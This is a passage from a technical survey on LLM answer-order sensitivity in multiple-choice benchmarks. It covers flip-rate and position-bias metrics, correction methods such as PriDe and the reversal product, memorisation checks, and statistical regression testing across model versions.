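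A difference of this kind could arise even if models are no more deferential about close decisions. As with a letter preference, a push of the same size on the logit scale changes the probability more when the options are nearly tied. Adding one logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 5% only to 13%.

A harmless edit is a fair control only if it is tested on the same items as the meaningful edit. If a researcher tested a gender swap on borderline applications and a reordering on obvious ones, the swap could appear to have a large effect even if gender made no difference. Testing only borderline items would also miss part of the effect. In the three models that opposing opinions moved most, stories with unanimous answers contributed about half of the total effect because there were so many of them.

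Deleting a line makes the control shorter, and any extra sentence might change some answers. A neutral sentence of the same length would test for this. The study includes a partial substitute, a line in the same wording that agrees with the replayed answer. In tests where the model seldom gave the replayed answer, this line made changes rarer in eight of ten models, while an opposing opinion made them much more common in nine. An extra sentence alone can't explain both results.

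Even a well-controlled flip rate doesn't show whether a model corrected mistakes or abandoned correct answers. Huang and Zhang therefore repeated the test with arithmetic problems. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones, by 51 points, and most of the effect came from replies in which it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily, by 16.5 points.

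### Testing whether a model has memorised a benchmark

Harmless reordering also tests whether a model has memorised a benchmark's questions. A model that saw the benchmark during training may do better when the options are in their original order. Researchers compare its accuracy in that order with its average accuracy over several shuffles. The differences between the shuffles show how much accuracy varies among orders the model is unlikely to have seen.

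*Seeing Is Locating* applied this test in November 2026 to 2,000 satellite images and 2,000 everyday photos, each with and without the location's coordinates. GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the original order in all four comparisons. That is a difference of 22 to 30 images out of 2,000, or about 1.4 to 2.8 times the standard deviation across three shuffles. The six open-weight models scored an average of 0.05 points higher with the original order over 24 comparisons, and did better with it in eight of them.

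GPT-6 Luna's result is suggestive but weak. Two of its four comparisons reuse the same images with coordinates added, so the four aren't independent. Also, three shuffles give only a rough estimate of the normal variation.

Position bias is a plausible alternative to memorisation as an explanation. The original order always puts the same classes at the top, so a model biased toward the top will do better in that order if those classes are common among the images. Shuffling spreads the advantage over all the classes. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't separate position bias from memorisation. The published examples also suggest that the original lists are alphabetical (one runs from "airplane" to "yacht"), which could make a class easier to find among 62 or 100 options.

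Testing models on new, unpublished photos with the same classes in the same order would help to show whether memorisation explains the advantage. A model can't have memorised the answers for those photos, so if the advantage remained, position bias or the arrangement of the list would be a better explanation.

In a different test, the same work showed the models four nearly identical descriptions of a place and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. The correct description occupied each position once, because GPT-6 Luna chose the first option 97% of the time. After averaging over the positions, the model favored the published description on 47.2% of 200 items, well above the 25% expected by chance. As a control, the test also used 200 descriptions that nobody had published, and the model favored the unaltered text exactly as often. Its preference for the published descriptions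 therefore isn't evidence that it had memorised them. The altered versions probably looked less natural in some way.

For two sets of species photos, the researchers didn't test the original order. Another model had ranked the possible species by likelihood, so the correct answer tended to be near the top. Any model that favoured options near the top would have done better in the original order without having memorised anything.

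### When a harmless edit is a poor control

A harmless edit can be a poor control if it differs from the meaningful edit in more than meaning, for example in length. The experiments with random letter strings showed that a one-line opinion needs a control about one line long.

The two edits should also be in the same place. With causal attention, a new name in the first line of an application can affect how the model processes everything after it, while swapping two options at the end affects only the last few lines.

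Edits of the same length and in the same place can still disturb the text to different degrees. *ChainCheck* (2026), which tests whether models recognise when the evidence is sufficient to answer a question, originally compared prompts with unequal numbers of edits. Some results on one dataset changed considerably when a follow-up control made the numbers equal. But the control required editing a second passage, which may have made the text less coherent, so it doesn't prove that the number of edits caused the original results.

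A related problem is that people can easily read the spelling mistakes in the survey experiment, such as "pvarite citziens", but a model may receive them as unusual sequences of tokens. An edit that is harmless for people can therefore severely disturb a model, and a real effect could look small by comparison.

Some edits that look harmless also carry meaning. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a false statement of the answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of it. These are the shares of questions on which the model gave the false answer:

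| Label | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% | 85.4% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% | 32.0% |

The label "Example:" would be a very poor neutral control because it implies that the statement it marks may not be about the question at hand. A model therefore has good reason to ignore the statement.

The team also tried the invented word "Zorple:" as a label, which keeps the format but has no meaning. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the false answer 88.4% of the time, slightly more often than with "Instruction:". The "Instruction:" label seems to make this model more obedient by 12 points when compared with no label, but the effect disappears when compared with the nonsense label. The model may therefore have reacted just to the presence of a label.

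In the invented example, changing one man's name to another's would be a better control for the gender swap than reordering the options. Replacing "James" with "Robert" edits the same word as replacing "James" with "Mary", but keeps the gender the same. The researcher would need many pairs of names, since a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. If changing to another man's name changed 3% of the answers, the excess for the gender swap would be six percentage points instead of one. Reordering set too high a baseline because it changed more answers than a change of name did.

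## What lowers the flip rate, and what a lower rate leaves out

Researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to option order by correcting the answers afterwards, changing the prompt or changing the model. Many judge success by how evenly the model's answers, or its accuracy, are spread across the option letters. But that spread can become more even while reordering the options still changes just as many answers, so comparing the methods requires checking what each score measures.

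### Three measures of unevenness

The measures below assume a balanced set of orderings, in which every option appears in every position equally often. The simplest such set is the cyclic rotations of the options.

RStd, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, measures how much accuracy depends on the position of the correct option. Let $A_j$ be a model's accuracy when every item has its correct option at letter $j$, and let $\bar{A}$ be the average over the $K$ letters. Then

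$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})^2}$$

The pooled selection-rate standard deviation, or pooled SD, doesn't use the correct answers. It pools the model's answers from all items and orderings, then compares the share $f(r)$ that falls on each position $r$ with an even share:

$$\text{pooled SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_r \left(f(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

Positional skew is calculated the same way, but only over the flipping items, with $g(r)$ as the share of their answers at position $r$. Phi-3-mini answered A all four times on the radiator question, so the shares for that item are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the skew is 0.43, the highest possible with four options.

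### Why one score can hide two different problems

Ok and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the pooled SD is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The proof starts with the items that don't flip. A model that chooses "heat" in every rotation returns each letter once, because "heat" occupies each position once. The answers to such an item are therefore spread evenly, and only flipping items can make the pooled shares uneven. If $FL$ is the flip rate, the pooled share at position $r$ is

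$$f(r) = (1 - FL)\,\frac{1}{K} + FL \cdot g(r)$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides leaves

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = FL\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every deviation from an even share is $FL$ times as large for all the answers as for those of the flipping items. The same must then be true of the standard deviations:

$$\text{pooled SD} = FL \times \text{positional skew}$$

Two invented models with four options show why this matters:

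| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 20% |
| Flipping items' answers on A, B, C, D | 0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| Pooled SD | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Across all their answers, both models choose A 29% of the time and D 21% of the time, so these rates don't distinguish the models. But the order changes the answer to twice as many questions for model X as for the other model.

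This also happens with real models. Ok and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained releases on the same benchmark. The pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the pairs where both clearly changed. The further-trained models usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could lean so strongly toward certain letters that the pooled SD rose.

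RStd splits in a similar way. A stable item is right at every letter or wrong at every letter, so it adds the same amount to each $A_j$. RStd is therefore the flip rate multiplied by the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the flipping items.

That second factor usually resembles the positional skew but can differ from it. Suppose a model alternates between "heat" and "light" as the radiator options rotate, so its answers fall on A, C, C and A. If "heat" is correct, the model is right when "heat" is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If "solar" were correct, the model would be wrong in every rotation and its accuracy wouldn't vary, although the flip and the skew would be the same.

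The product equals the pooled SD exactly only when the orderings are balanced. When Ok and colleagues instead drew four orderings at random, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

### Dividing out a preference for a letter

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favors each letter and removes that preference from its answers. It works in four steps:

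1. Choose a small sample of the items, such as 5%, and run each one in every rotation.
2. For each sampled item, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Convert the averages back to probabilities that add up to one.
3. Average these probabilities over the sampled items to get one estimated preference per letter.
4. On the remaining items, divide the probability of each letter by the preference for that letter, then choose the option with the largest result.

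The second step works because each option has appeared once under each letter. If a letter's score is the option's content score plus a preference for that letter, content adds the same amount to every letter's average, so the averages differ only because of the preferences.

The correction can fix some orders of the radiator question and still leave a flip. Suppose PriDe estimated a preference of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters (invented figures). In the first rotation, "electrical" at A goes from a probability of 0.56 to a score of 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4, and "heat" at B goes from 0.44 to 0.44 / 0.20 = 2.2, so the answer changes to "heat". The same happens in the second rotation. In the third, "light" gets 0.68 / 0.40 = 1.7 and "heat" gets 0.32 / 0.20 = 1.6, so the answer is still "light". If the answer in the canonical order stays the same, Phi-3-mini would be right in three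 orders instead of one, but the item would still count as a flip.

Ok and colleagues found something similar. On benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe stopped 3.5% of the items from flipping but made another 2.7% start. However, among the items that had flipped before PriDe, the share of answers on the model's favorite letter dropped from 34.9% to 22.8%.

### Combining the answers from several orderings

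Other methods run the same question with its options in more than one order. Wei and colleagues proposed one in 2024, the reversal product, which runs the options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content, and chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so each option's log score includes the model's preference for its original letter plus its preference for the mirrored one (A pairs with D, and B with C).

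How much this helps depends on how the preference is spread across the positions. If positions A to D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points on the logit scale, every option gets 3 points in total across the two orders, and the preference cancels. If only A is worth points, say 4, an option at A or D gets 4 points in total and an option at B or C gets none. The preference for A has become a preference for the two outer positions. It is half as strong relative to the content, because the content counts in both orders and the 4 points count in only one.

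Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' scores on MMLU. A steady front-to-back preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, while a preference for the outer positions remained almost in full. On average, about half of the unevenness in the models' own letter preferences remains after the reversal.

The simplest way to combine orderings is a majority vote. A script collects the answers from all the rotations, replaces each letter with the content of that option, and returns the most frequent content, with a fixed rule for ties. The vote uses the same four prompts whichever rotation comes first, so its flip rate over the rotations is zero by construction and doesn't measure answer quality.

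That zero also does not extend to other orders, because a different shuffle produces a different set of rotations, which may change the vote. Without voting, about one in ten items that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orderings.

Voting also adds little accuracy. In tests by Hanna and Feng on 1,140 MMLU questions, a vote over the rotations beat a single answer by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

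### PriDe and the reversal product compared

Ok and colleagues applied PriDe and the reversal product to the same answers from their open-weight models, on the benchmarks with at least three options. In this table, the accuracy range is the gap between the best and worst letters for the correct option to be at. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order on a benchmark depends on the rotation. The changes in flip rate and skew are proportional changes, averaged on a log scale:

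| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Stable-wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

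PriDe and the reversal product both roughly halved the accuracy range and lowered RStd from 6.4 points to 3.6, so they are about equally good by those two measures. But PriDe did not change the flip rate or how often the ranking of models depended on the rotation. The reversal product is clearly better for someone who needs the same answer in every order.

Stable-wrong items rose more than twice as much as accuracy, but much of that rise did not come from losing correct answers. About two in five of the newly stable-wrong items had already been wrong in every rotation, with the model's answer only moving from one wrong option to another. In nine cases out of ten, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often.

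However, the reversal product stops some wrong answers from changing with the order without correcting them, which removes a sign that the model may be wrong.

### Accuracy, flip rate and RStd moving separately

Hanna and Feng's main experiment compared several ways of asking the same questions. In the baseline, the model returned only a letter. In a second version it reasoned briefly first. In a two-step version, it wrote a free-text answer without seeing the options, and then matched that answer to an option in a second request. The last version replaced the second request with a script that compared the wording. These are some of the results on MMLU, with RStd in percentage points:

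| Model | Method | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Letter only | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reasoning first | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Two steps | 81.6% | 12.6% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Free text matched by a script | 46.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Letter only | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning first | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.8 |
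| Llama-3.1-8B | Two steps | 59.4% | 49.4% | 8.8 |

Reasoning improved all three measures for GPT-4.1 mini, while the two-step prompt made its answers more stable but no more accurate. Reasoning also raised Llama's accuracy and nearly eliminated the imbalance between letters, but its answers still flipped on more than half of the questions.

This is possible because RStd is the product of the flip rate and the spread in the flipping items' accuracy across the letters. The spread fell from about 10 points to 1.5. Reordering the options changed the answer to about as many questions as before, but the changes no longer favored particular positions of the correct option.

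The script produced no flips because neither the free text nor the comparison depended on the order of the options, but accuracy fell by 35 points. The script found no match for 155 of the 1,140 answers, and only 54% of the matches it found were correct. When GPT-4.1 mini could see the options while writing its text, the same script scored 83.4%, so the main problem was probably that the model's wording had differed from that of the options. However, the flip rate also went back up to 16.9%.

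Results on one benchmark don't always hold on another. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. The two-step result for Llama is uncertain because Hanna and Feng had to use a different hosted version of the model and couldn't check that the two versions were equivalent. They ran all four models through commercial services without measuring a noise floor for the rotations, so some of the flips in the table may be random variation.

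### Withholding answers, rewriting the evidence and reasoning longer

Paruchuri and colleagues tested several remedies that need no retraining, all on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. The first was to ask twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagreed. They compared this with majority votes over 26 combinations of model, dataset and kind of order:

| Policy | Calls | Average accuracy |
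|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 62.9% |
| Withhold on disagreement | 2 | 64.8% of the answers given |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |

Withholding answers looks like the easiest way to gain two points, but it left about a fifth of the questions unanswered. The policy makes sense if a person or a stronger model handles those questions, but it does worse than a single call if unanswered questions count as errors. Comparing two replies also caught only 47% to 80% of the text items that flipped over six orderings, so agreement between two replies doesn't prove that an answer is stable. Voting gained little because when a model is wrong in most orderings, the vote will also be wrong.

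The second remedy had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On difficult medical questions, Gemini-Pro's flip rate fell from 30% to 18%, while Gemini-Flash's rose from 26% to 30%. Gemini-Pro's rate hardly changed on MMLU-Pro (10% to 9%) or CommonsenseQA (6% to 7%), and neither model's rate changed on mathematics questions with pictures. The tests used only 50 or 100 items each, so even the 12-point improvement is uncertain. A basic weakness of the approach is that the order of the evidence can still affect the standard version, since the model reads the evidence in a particular order before rewriting it. Adding a step to reconcile several passes brought Gemini-Pro's flip rate back up to 29%.

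Longer reasoning lowered the flip rate on hard questions. When the team raised Gemini-Pro's limit from about 1,000 reasoning tokens to 24,000, its flip rate on the medical questions fell from 41% to 28%. On MMLU-Pro, both models' flip rates stayed between 8% and 12% at every limit, although their accuracy rose. Telling the models that the order was irrelevant made little or no difference on average.

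### Designs in which the order can't matter

If a prompt contains only one answer option, the model's score for that option can't depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng had each model score every option separately from 0 to 100 and took the highest-scoring option as its answer. On MMLU, this was slightly more accurate than asking for a letter for GPT-4.1 mini (82.5% versus 81.8%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (85.9% versus 84.5%), but less accurate for Qwen2.5-7B (67.5% versus 74.3%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9% versus 59.1%).

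On 23% to 27% of the questions, the weaker models gave two or more options the same top score, and a fixed rule had to pick one. Scoring options separately also prevents the model from comparing them, and it fails on options such as "all of the above".

Another approach shows the model all the options but hides their order. A transformer gets order information from the numbers that mark each token's position and from the rule about which tokens can attend to which others. An order-blind layout gives every option the same starting position and stops the options from attending to one another. The option "Heat" then has the same vectors whether it is listed first or last.

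Set-Based Prompting (McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) changes both of these components in an existing model without retraining it. According to Hanna and Feng's summary, the order can no longer affect the output, and accuracy usually stays within the range that ordinary reordering would produce. The method therefore makes the output stable with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't improve accuracy. Set-LLM (Egressy and Stühmer, 2026) is also permutation-invariant, meaning that its output is the same in every order. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest it for future work but didn't test it.

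### Training on shuffled options

If a model has learned to rely on option position, training it on questions with the options randomly reshuffled each time might reduce that reliance. But any training on similar questions can also reduce flips by making the model better at the task. Separating the two effects requires a control model trained on the same questions without shuffling.

Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, ran this comparison in November 2026 with Laya, the typed decision model that often flipped its answers in the test on social stereotypes. Laya reads a question and all its options at once, then scores each option. They trained it on 2,818 questions and tested it on 951 questions with three, five or twelve options. They also trained a version with an order-blind layout, which Laya's developers had written but never used in a published model.

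The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which 12 options had identical descriptions. It shows how many times more probability the most favored position received than the least favored:

| Version | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Position preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 times |
| Trained without shuffling | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 times |
| Trained with shuffling | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 times |
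| Trained with shuffling and order-blind layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 times |

The flip rate fell by almost 19 points after training with shuffling, but the control shows that ordinary training accounts for more than 14 of them. The remaining 4.2 points are uncertain because results vary with the random starting point of training. Over four runs with shuffling, the flip rate averaged 8.5% and ranged from 7.2% to 9.6%. Over three runs without it, the rate averaged 11.3% and ranged from 8.6% to 13.8%. The best run without shuffling had a lower flip rate than two of the runs with it.

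Shuffling also left the model with a clear preference for certain positions when the descriptions gave it no basis for choosing. On ordinary questions the content usually outweighs this preference, but the preference could still decide a near tie. The order-blind layout nearly removed both the preference and the flips, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Another language model wrote all the training and test questions and their answers, and Khan and Logesh L dropped any question on which a second pass by the same model disagreed. The rise in accuracy may therefore partly reflect familiarity with that model's style. Such familiarity affects the comparison between shuffled and unshuffled training less, since both versions learned from the same questions.

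Ordinary training removed many flips, which fits a broader pattern of higher accuracy going with fewer flips. Across Ok and colleagues' models and benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. It was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or lower. The flip cap sets no limit at those accuracies, so it can't explain the whole relationship.

Training can also reward consistency. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In a permutation-aware version by Jinquan Zheng and colleagues (2026), the group covers different orders of the same question. As Ok and colleagues describe it, an answer earns a reward if it matches the option chosen most often across the orders. This targets flips more directly than PriDe does. By itself, though, such a reward would also favor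 a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, so accuracy and the share of stable-wrong items also need checking.

### What each method guarantees and costs

The methods differ in how many calls they need and how much access to the model they require. These figures are for a question with four options:

| Method | Calls per question | Access needed | Guaranteed to give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
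| PriDe | About 1.15 | Letter probabilities | No |
| Reversal product | 2 | Letter probabilities | In an order and its reverse |
| Majority vote over rotations | 4 | Answers only | In all four rotations |
| Withholding on disagreement | 2 | Answers only | No |
| Scoring options separately | 4 | Answers only | In every order |
| Order-blind layout | 1 | The model's internals | In every order |
| Training on shuffled options | 1, after training | The model's parameters | No |

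PriDe's figure is based on four calls for each item in the 5% sample and one for every other item. Longer reasoning needs only one call per item, but that call can use many times as much compute.

These guarantees assume that the same prompt always gives the same output. On a commercial service, a majority vote can change because one of its four calls came out differently, and separate scoring can change when two options have nearly equal scores. To measure the noise floor for one of these methods, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure rather than a single prompt. For the majority vote, that means repeating all four calls and the vote.

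## Regression tests across model versions

Flip rates and the success of any remedy are specific to the model version tested. The next version may flip more often, be biased toward a different answer letter, or get questions wrong that the old one got right. Anyone who has built a product on the model therefore needs to repeat the measurements before switching, using the same reordered questions for both versions.

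Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) made the general case for such tests in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. Providers often update their models silently, and a case study on detecting toxic text showed that an update can make an existing prompt perform worse. They also argued that the usual regression testing methods need rethinking for language models, because correctness is harder to define, small prompt changes matter, and the same prompt can give different outputs.

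Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, describe a company that replaces the model behind its chatbot and reruns the test cases from the first release. They doubt that tests built for websites, which flag any difference from the old output, can work when a model words its answer differently each time. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem because a script can compare the chosen options instead of the wording.

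A negative flip is a right answer that becomes wrong after a model is updated. The idea comes from work on models other than language models. According to *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), Yan and colleagues defined it in 2021 and showed that a model's average performance and its agreement with the previous version's correct answers are different properties.

### The procedure

1. Screen the items for questions whose answer depends on the order. If someone corrects an item later, run both versions again on the corrected set.
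2. Fix the orderings and settings. Both versions need the same orderings, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and rule for extracting answers.
3. Run both versions with repeats. For four-option questions, that could mean four rotations and four identical calls in canonical order, or 8,000 calls for 500 items and two versions. Alternate between the versions so that a change in the service affects both.
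4. Convert each letter to the content of the option it labeled.
5. Compare the versions item by item. For each item, record whether each version flipped and whether its canonical answer was right.
6. Apply a threshold chosen before the first run.

The third step is to measure each version's noise floor. Suppose the old version flips on 12% of items over the rotations and 4% over the identical calls, while the new version flips on 15% and 7%. The ordering excess is 8 points for both. Users of the new version would get less stable answers, probably because of more random variation rather than greater sensitivity to order.

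Official guidance supports most of these steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide recommends running several trials per item, agreeing on a plan before collecting any data, and recording the model version, provider, code and settings. It also recommends keeping the full logs, which would let a team recount its flips later under a different rule.

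Under the same guidance, both versions should always be scored the same way, but their prompts can differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. A regression test usually checks only whether an existing prompt still works, so both versions need the same prompt.

A team may also have to change the prompt. Ueno and colleagues expect prompt work on a new model to take about as much effort as it did for the original product. The team should then test three combinations: the old version with the old prompt, the new version with the old prompt, and the new version with the new prompt. Comparing the first two shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of changing the prompt.

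### Three ways a new version can be worse

A new version can change its answers more often when the options move, develop a preference for a position, or give wrong answers in canonical order where the old version was right. Each failure can occur without the others, so each needs its own test:

| Failure | What to compare between the versions |
|---|---|
| More flips | Number of items whose chosen content changes over the rotations |
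| New position preference | Share of answers on each letter over all the rotations |
| Negative flips | Items right in canonical order with the old version and wrong with the new one |

Suppose both versions flip on 12% of items. On those items, the old version's answers are spread evenly across the four letters, but 55% of the new version's answers are A. The flip rates would show no change, and the share of A answers over all items and rotations would rise only from 25% to 28.6%.

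A significance test for that rise can't treat the answers as independent, because four come from each item. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 items at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the versions each time. The spread of these differences estimates the uncertainty.

The radiator question shows how an answer can get worse even as flips disappear. Suppose the old version chose "heat" in canonical order and "light" in one rotation, while the new version chooses "light" every time. The new version no longer flips and shows no letter bias, but it has lost the right answer it gave in canonical order, and the item is now stable-wrong.

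A report should state the denominator of its negative flip rate. If the old version answers 400 of 500 items correctly in canonical order and the new version gets 25 of those 400 wrong, the rate is 5% of all items or 6.3% of the items the old version answered correctly.

Some negative flips are noise. If a model guesses evenly between a right and a wrong answer on 40 items, about ten of them will go from right to wrong between two runs of the same version. To control for this, the team can use the repeated calls to count how many right answers become wrong between two runs of the old version, and subtract that from the number that do so after the update.

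### A comparison on 500 items

In this invented example, the old version flips on 60 items and the new one on 75, including 35 on which both flip:

| | New version flips | New version is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version flips** | 35 | 25 |
| **Old version is stable** | 40 | 400 |

The flip rate rose from 12% to 15%. McNemar's test compares the 25 with the 40:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40 - 25)^2}{40 + 25} = 3.46, \qquad p \approx 0.06$$

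With a continuity correction, a common adjustment for small counts, $p$ is about 0.08. An unpaired test, which treats the results as coming from two separate sets of 500 questions, would give about 0.17. Pairing helps because some questions are fragile with both versions, and the paired test removes that shared variation.

With four times as many items and the same proportions, only the new version would flip on 160 items and only the old one on 100. The flip rates would still be 12% for the old version and 15% for the new one, but $\chi^2$ would be 13.8 and $p$ about 0.0002.

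The first result is therefore poor evidence that the versions are equally stable. If the flip rate really had risen from 12% to 15%, a test with 500 items and this much overlap would detect a significant difference slightly less than half the time. If a team approved every update with $p$ above 0.05, testing fewer items would make approval more likely.

### Choosing an acceptable rise

To avoid rewarding small tests, the team can use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any rise is acceptably small. The team first chooses a margin, the largest rise it would accept. It then calculates an upper limit for the true rise and approves the update only if that limit is below the margin. An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction, which matters if the team wants to show that the version hasn't changed much either way.

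With $b$ items that flip only with the old version, $c$ that flip only with the new one and $N$ items in total, the standard error of the rise is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c - b)^2}{N}}$$

The one-sided 95% upper limit is the observed rise plus 1.645 standard errors. With a margin of five points, the two examples give different decisions:

| Items | Observed rise | Standard error | Upper limit | Decision |
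|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 points | 1.6 points | 5.6 points | Not approved |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 0.8 points | 4.3 points | Approved |

The larger test shows that the new version flips more often and that the increase is probably less than five points. The smaller test can't establish either. With a margin as narrow as two points, a team would need about 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of approving a version that was no worse, assuming the versions disagreed as much as in this example.

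The margin depends on how much harm a flip does, so the data can't determine it. Five points may be fine for a quiz app but too much for a tool that sorts medical referrals. The team should also compare two runs of the old version, since a margin smaller than the usual difference between runs could reject a model that hadn't changed.

Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If a team tests 20 subjects separately and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one result with $p$ below 0.05, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's method controls this risk. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

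Suppose the tests for negative flips, position preference and flip rate have p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.06. The first is below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so the team can report a rise in negative flips. The second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the method stops there, although 0.03 would have been significant if it were the only test.

This correction reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. A team that approves an update only if it passes all three non-inferiority tests doesn't need the correction, because adding tests can only make approval harder.

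### When a change in the flip rate is misleading

The flip rate can fall because a new version knows more answers, even if order affects it just as much on the questions it doesn't know. If $A$ is the average accuracy over $K$ rotations, the flip cap that Ok and colleagues derive is

$$\text{flip rate} \le \min\bigl(1,\; K(1 - A)\bigr)$$

These invented figures show how a more accurate version can flip half as often:

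| Share of items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every rotation | 70% | 85% |
| Flips | 24% | 12% |
| Same wrong answer in every rotation | 6% | 3% |

If the flipping items are right in half of the rotations, accuracy rises from 82% to 91%, which lowers the flip cap from 72% to 36%. But in both versions, 80% of the items that the model doesn't always get right flip (24 of 30 and 12 of 15). Users benefit from the lower flip rate, but a developer couldn't fairly claim to have made the model less dependent on order.

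Even the 80% is an imperfect comparison, because the new version's remaining errors are probably on harder questions. It is better to group the questions by difficulty in advance, using a third model's answers, and compare the two versions within each group.

The team also has to count flips the same way for both versions. In *Bits or permutations?*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave different answers in 28% of pairs of orders, but changed its answer at least once across eight orders on 55% of questions. If a team used the first measure for the old version and the second for the new one, the flip rate would appear to roughly double even if the model had not changed.

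Silent changes by the provider are harder to control. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a service may run a model in a degraded state because of compression, software bugs or a wrongly configured prompt template, and average scores may not reveal this. Different companies can also run the same model with materially different results. A team that suspects a change can rerun a small fixed set of items on the old version at regular intervals. If the new answers differ from the earlier ones by more than repeated calls usually do, the earlier results are no longer a valid baseline. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the team has only its stored answers and can't tell whether a difference comes from the new model or from a change in the service.

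Developers can train on a public test set. A model that has memorised the text of the right answers can pick them out in whatever order the options appear, so its flip rate on those questions would fall even if reordering still affected it on new ones. Comparing improvement on the public questions with improvement on similar private ones would help detect this.

Private questions also lose value if a team keeps adjusting its prompts until they pass. The Network's guidance suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. With 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150. On 150 items, the rise from 12% to 15% would mean roughly eight items that flip only with the old version and 12 only with the new one, giving a $p$ of about 0.4. The guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a regression test needs a far larger final set than they would provide here.

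### Upgrading a search program

RAGFlip (October 2026) is a detailed example of item-by-item comparison, although what changed was a search program, not a language model. Such programs find passages for a language model to use in its answer. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, with three programs based on neural networks: BGE, E5 and SPLADE. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage was among the first results. These are the figures for E5, with ten results per search, on three sets of questions:

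| Question set | BM25 succeeds | E5 succeeds | Gained | Lost | Lost, as share of BM25's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1,600 | 2,959 | 1,422 | 63 | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | 6,484 | 7,073 | 745 | 156 | 2.4% |
| FiQA | 306 | 433 | 165 | 38 | 12.4% |

The 45 comparisons covered three new programs, three question sets and five lengths of the result list. In every comparison, the new program succeeded on more questions than BM25 but failed on some where BM25 had succeeded. When only the first result counted, it failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded.

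Some losses would occur after almost any change, so Irankhah and Arif also made small adjustments to BM25's settings. With ten results on Natural Questions, the two adjusted versions lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the new programs. These adjustments serve the same purpose as a harmless edit to a prompt, but they are somewhat arbitrary, and larger ones would probably have lost more.

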